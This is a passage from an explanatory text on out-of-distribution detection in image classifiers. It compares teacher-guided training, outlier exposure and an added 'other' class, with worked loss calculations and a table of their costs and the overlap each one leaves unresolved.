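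The method reduced the average FPR@95 by 11.61 percentage points for Mahalanobis, 10.78 for ViM and 12.87 for nearest neighbours (KNN). Subtracting these reductions from the ordinary ResNet-50 averages given earlier for other domains, 25.6% for Mahalanobis and 35.0% for KNN, would leave about 14% and 22%. These are large improvements, but the remaining errors are still far above the 0.9% for the pretrained features themselves. Teacher-guided training is therefore less accurate at detecting other domains than using those features directly, but it avoids running a second network on every image.

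One possible reason for the remaining errors is that the teacher guides the classifier only on the training images. A classifier trained only on satellite photographs learns to copy how the teacher's features vary among those photographs, but it may not copy how they would respond to an X-ray. As in the earlier example with *z* = *c*, two networks can agree on every training image and still differ on other images.

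### Training with outliers

Outlier exposure deals more directly with a cause of overlap, the absence of unknown classes from training. It adds images of other things to the training data and teaches the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it sees them. With *C* classes, a common form of the loss is

average over ID images of −log *p*ᵧ + *λ* · average over outliers of −(1/*C*) Σₖ log *p*ₖ,

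where *p*ᵧ is the probability of the correct class and *λ* sets the weight of the outliers. With four classes, an outlier adds 1.39*λ* if each class gets a probability of 0.25, which is the minimum. It adds about 3.46*λ* if one class gets 0.97 and the others 0.01 each.

If dogs had been among the outliers in the earlier experiment with airplanes, cats and trucks, training would have encouraged the network to learn the difference between dogs and cats. The network might still mistake a fox for a cat, because learning to recognise dogs doesn't require separating foxes from cats.

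Li and colleagues found that accuracy under covariate shift fell by over 10% with outlier exposure. This is a serious problem because a classifier should still recognise familiar objects when their appearance changes. The drop is plausibly because unusual images of known classes resemble some of the outliers. If the outliers include many drawings, the network may learn to assign low confidence to drawings in general, including those of a known class such as dogs.

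Outlier exposure also treats uncertainty about the class as a sign of novelty, so it can raise false alarms on photographs that show two known classes. Adding an "other" class to the classifier avoids these false alarms. The network trains on ID images with their usual labels and on outliers labelled "other", and the detector rejects images with a high probability of "other". A photograph of a cat and a dog might get 0.48 for "cat", 0.48 for "dog" and 0.04 for "other". Its MSP is only 0.48, but the detector can accept it because the probability of "other" is low.

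In Li and colleagues' tests, the added class worked only for OOD inputs like those seen in training. The probability of "other" estimates how much more common an input is among the training outliers than among ID images, so it can fail when later OOD inputs differ from those outliers. The score −*x* failed for the same reason in the bell-curve example when the OOD data lay on the other side. Lee and Kang's probe had a milder form of this problem.

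Outliers are therefore difficult to choose. They need to cover the kinds of new input that will appear later, which the developers may not know. They also need to exclude the known classes, because unnoticed cat images labelled "other" train the network to reject cats. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected test sets, and their findings suggest that such mistakes are easy to make.

### Costs and remaining overlap

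None of these options can separate images that could equally well be ID or OOD. The last column of the table lists the other cases each option leaves unresolved.

| Option | Extra computation | Extra data | Still post-hoc? | Remaining overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier layers | Statistics for several layers; for PRISM, under 1% more running time in batches of 16 or more | Labelled ID images, but no OOD images | Yes | Inputs that look alike in all the chosen layers after pooling |
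| Statistics from before pooling | One or two statistics per channel | No OOD images | Yes | Inputs with the same final activation maps |
| Domain filtering | A second network and a nearest-neighbour search for each image | ID images and a pretrained encoder | Yes, because the classifier doesn't change | New classes within the domain that the class-based detector also misses |
| Teacher-guided training | Retraining with the teacher, but nothing extra at test time | ID images and a pretrained teacher | No, though the score afterwards can be | Differences that the classifier doesn't learn from the teacher |
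| Outlier exposure | Retraining on ID images and outliers | A collection of outliers | No | New inputs unlike the outliers |
| Added "other" class | Retraining with one more output | Outliers labelled "other" | No | New inputs unlike the outliers |
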